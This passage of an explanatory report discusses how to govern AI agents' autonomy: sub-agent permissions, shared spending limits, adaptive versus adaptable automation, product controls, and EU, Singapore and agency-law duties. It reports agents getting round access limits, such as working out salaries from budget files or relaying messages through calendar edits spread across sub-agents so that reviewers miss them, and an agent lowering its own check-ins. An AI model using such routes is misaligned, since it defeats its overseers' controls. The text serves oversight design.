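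Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the business's limits. The constitution relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour and less on a formal record of each task. Under it, Claude should also be more cautious about instructions to unlock extra behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that when Claude is unsure, the constitution favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

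Instructions to a model, including these two documents, don't replace enforcement by software. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### Sub-agents and wider permissions

Many agents now pass part of a task to sub-agents that they start themselves. Neither an agent nor its sub-agents may widen the permissions the agent was given. Otherwise, an agent that can't raise its own spending limit could start a sub-agent with a higher one. The *Model Spec* applies this rule by holding sub-agents, and any they create in turn, to the original scope and any later changes to it, including a request to stop. Creating sub-agents at all needs explicit authorisation.

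Approvals need the same protection. If a sub-agent tells the main agent that the manager has approved a payment, the payment software should check for the manager's own approval. Anthropic's constitution likewise says that when an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself.

It is easy to check that each sub-agent has no permission its parent lacks, but this doesn't limit what the sub-agents can do in total. Suppose the surveyors' agent may spend £200 on a task and starts three sub-agents, each with the same limit. The three sub-agents can spend £600 between them unless all their payments count towards one total. Limits on emails and deletions need shared totals for the same reason.

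Information is harder to track than money. One sub-agent might be able to read the fee files but not send email, while another can email clients but not open files. Each has less freedom than the main agent, but if the first passes a summary to the second, a client may see another client's fees. The firm requires approval for outgoing mail after an agent has read a confidential file, but this rule won't prevent the leak if the software checks only what the second sub-agent has read. The software has to keep the confidential label on the summary when it passes between agents.

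Even labelling can fail if nobody has marked the original material as confidential. In a submission to the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that cannot access the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters. In another example, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Each step is within the agent's permissions. If several sub-agents carry out the steps, these may be in separate records, so a person who reviews one record sees nothing wrong.

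Safin and Balta add that delegation raises a system's effective autonomy, because a sub-agent does work that would otherwise have gone to a person, and that it makes errors harder to attribute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats managing multi-agent systems as a continuing research problem. The surveyors could avoid much of this problem by restricting sub-agents to reading and drafting, and having one agent with one set of limits do all the sending and paying.

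### Who may change the level during the work

Researchers distinguish *adaptive* automation, in which the machine changes its own level of autonomy, from *adaptable* automation, in which the person changes it. An adaptive system saves the person the effort of choosing a level, but may change it at the wrong moment. Leaving the choice to the person keeps them in control, but adds to their work when they may already be busy.

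Experiments have found advantages both in letting the system decide when to automate a task and in letting the person decide. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*, had people do several flight-related tasks at once. In one experiment, the system used their brain signals to decide when to automate a tracking task. In another, people switched the automation on and off themselves. They reported a higher workload and knew less about the instrument readings than people in the first experiment, though other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

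In *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) found a different trade-off among people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles. When participants chose the level of automation themselves, their workload was again higher, but they detected more changes and were more confident in their decisions than when the system adjusted the level based on their performance.

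A third experiment more directly addresses when a machine should give work back. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display during three 30-minute sessions while doing other tasks. All groups missed many automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. A system that temporarily reduces its own autonomy can therefore help its supervisor catch more of its failures later.

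None of this is good evidence for letting an agent increase its own autonomy. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a programming agent that does so to a limited extent. In tests with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent inferred that the user preferred fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. Warning signs such as security-sensitive files still triggered a check, whatever the agent had inferred.

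A high approval rate is weak evidence that someone wants fewer questions. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests and one is wrong. A careful manager approves 49, or 98%, while a manager who reads nothing approves all 50. Judged by approval rate, both would seem to want fewer questions, the careless manager slightly more so. The average Claude Code user, who approves 97% of prompts, would seem to want fewer questions too.

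An agent may lower its own autonomy, but only a person may raise it. An unnecessary reduction usually means a delay and a question, whereas an unjustified increase can lose money or expose a client's data before anyone notices. The agent can still propose an increase and show the evidence for it. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body had staff confirm where each incoming document should go. It removed this step after the system's accuracy improved, but kept human review for documents the system routed with low confidence. The system's designers based the change on the expected number of misdirected documents, which is much better evidence than how often staff clicked "approve".

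Reductions need care too. An agent that stops after cancelling the old room but before booking the new one leaves the clients with nowhere to meet, so it should finish or reverse such a pair of steps if its limits allow. A reduction can lapse at the end of the task so that the manager doesn't have to restore twenty settings by hand. This doesn't count as the agent raising its own autonomy, because it returns to a level the manager has already chosen.

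### What 30 agents let users control

A user can tighten a setting only if the product has one. Staufer and colleagues checked this for 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025:

- Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they carried out work autonomously.
- Three agents operated from a command line asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four agents that work in a browser asked only at high-risk steps such as signing in or paying.
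- Five offered a mode for watching critical actions live.
- Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to take part once a task had started.
- Twelve either offered no monitoring of usage or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

The researchers didn't test the products, so some may have had controls that their makers hadn't documented, and many will have changed since. The index still shows that the party nominally in charge of a setting may have no way to use it.

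Business platforms left more to the deployer. Seven of the 13 described options for setting up safeguards but documented no isolated environment to contain the agent's actions. HubSpot requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. On some platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping them all. A firm using such a platform has to interrupt both its invoice agent and its booking agent to deal with a fault in either, which gives it a reason to hesitate when it should act quickly.

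### What the law and official guidance assign

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between provider and deployer, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment.

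An agent that books meetings would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. If a firm in the EU had the same agent rank job applicants, the firm would probably take on the duties in Article 26. These duties depend on what the agent is used for, so a firm can acquire them without changing any of the agent's permissions.

Singapore's guidance covers agents more directly. The government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes limits on tools, permissions and the agent's operating environment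 as the framework's main defence. Under the framework, organisations should allocate responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users.

Users need to know enough to carry out their share. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework's minimum is to tell them what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. The surveyors could put this on one page and give it to each new member of staff.

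Under the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a firm may have to honour a deal that exceeds a ceiling it set privately. A person acting for the firm has actual authority to do what the firm has permitted. The person also has apparent authority if the firm's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the person has permission. A computer program can't be an agent in this legal sense, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. But a firm that deploys a program can still be responsible for its statements. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information about fares from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

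The surveyors' private rule against accepting quotes may therefore not protect them if a caterer relies on an email from the firm's address. They can reduce the risk by having the agent state in every message to suppliers that only a named person can accept offers.

### Whether the law should require approval

Anthropic opposes regulations that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, argues that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". In its submission to NIST, Anthropic says that if people must approve every step, they might as well do the task themselves. It wants people to set the direction, review results and intervene when something goes wrong instead.

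Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but the evidence on how people answer approval prompts supports its position on this point. Requiring more prompts could make each one less effective while letting a firm claim that a person had checked everything.

The case for mandates is stronger when they cover only a few actions. Monitoring doesn't help with an email that sends in a second or a payment that nobody can recover, because there is no time to intervene. A deployer may also decide that approval isn't worth the trouble when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and only a binding rule would change that decision. Nor does voluntary oversight reliably increase as tasks get harder. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on Anthropic's developer platform, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool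 calls in simple tasks but 67% in complex ones.

A required checkpoint is also easy to inspect. Safin and Balta point out that a fixed pause occurs at a known step however confident the agent is, so an auditor knows where to look. If the agent decides when to ask, an auditor also has to judge whether it should have asked when it didn't.

Existing rules mostly take this narrower approach. Article 14 requires effective oversight but not approval of each action. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, however, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Singapore's framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints and before specified actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

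Neither side's argument settles which actions belong on the list. Making large payments, permanently deleting other people's records and disclosing sensitive personal data are reasonable candidates, because the harm is serious, hard to reverse and may fall on people who never agreed to it. Sending ordinary emails is also irreversible, but it is not a reasonable candidate because there are too many for a person to read each one properly.

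A mandate should also require a test of whether the approvals work. Singapore's framework suggests that organisations audit how effective their human approvals are (Human Resources Online, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). For the surveyors, an auditor could take last quarter's wrong payments, count how many the manager approved, and check whether the approval screen showed the information needed to refuse them.
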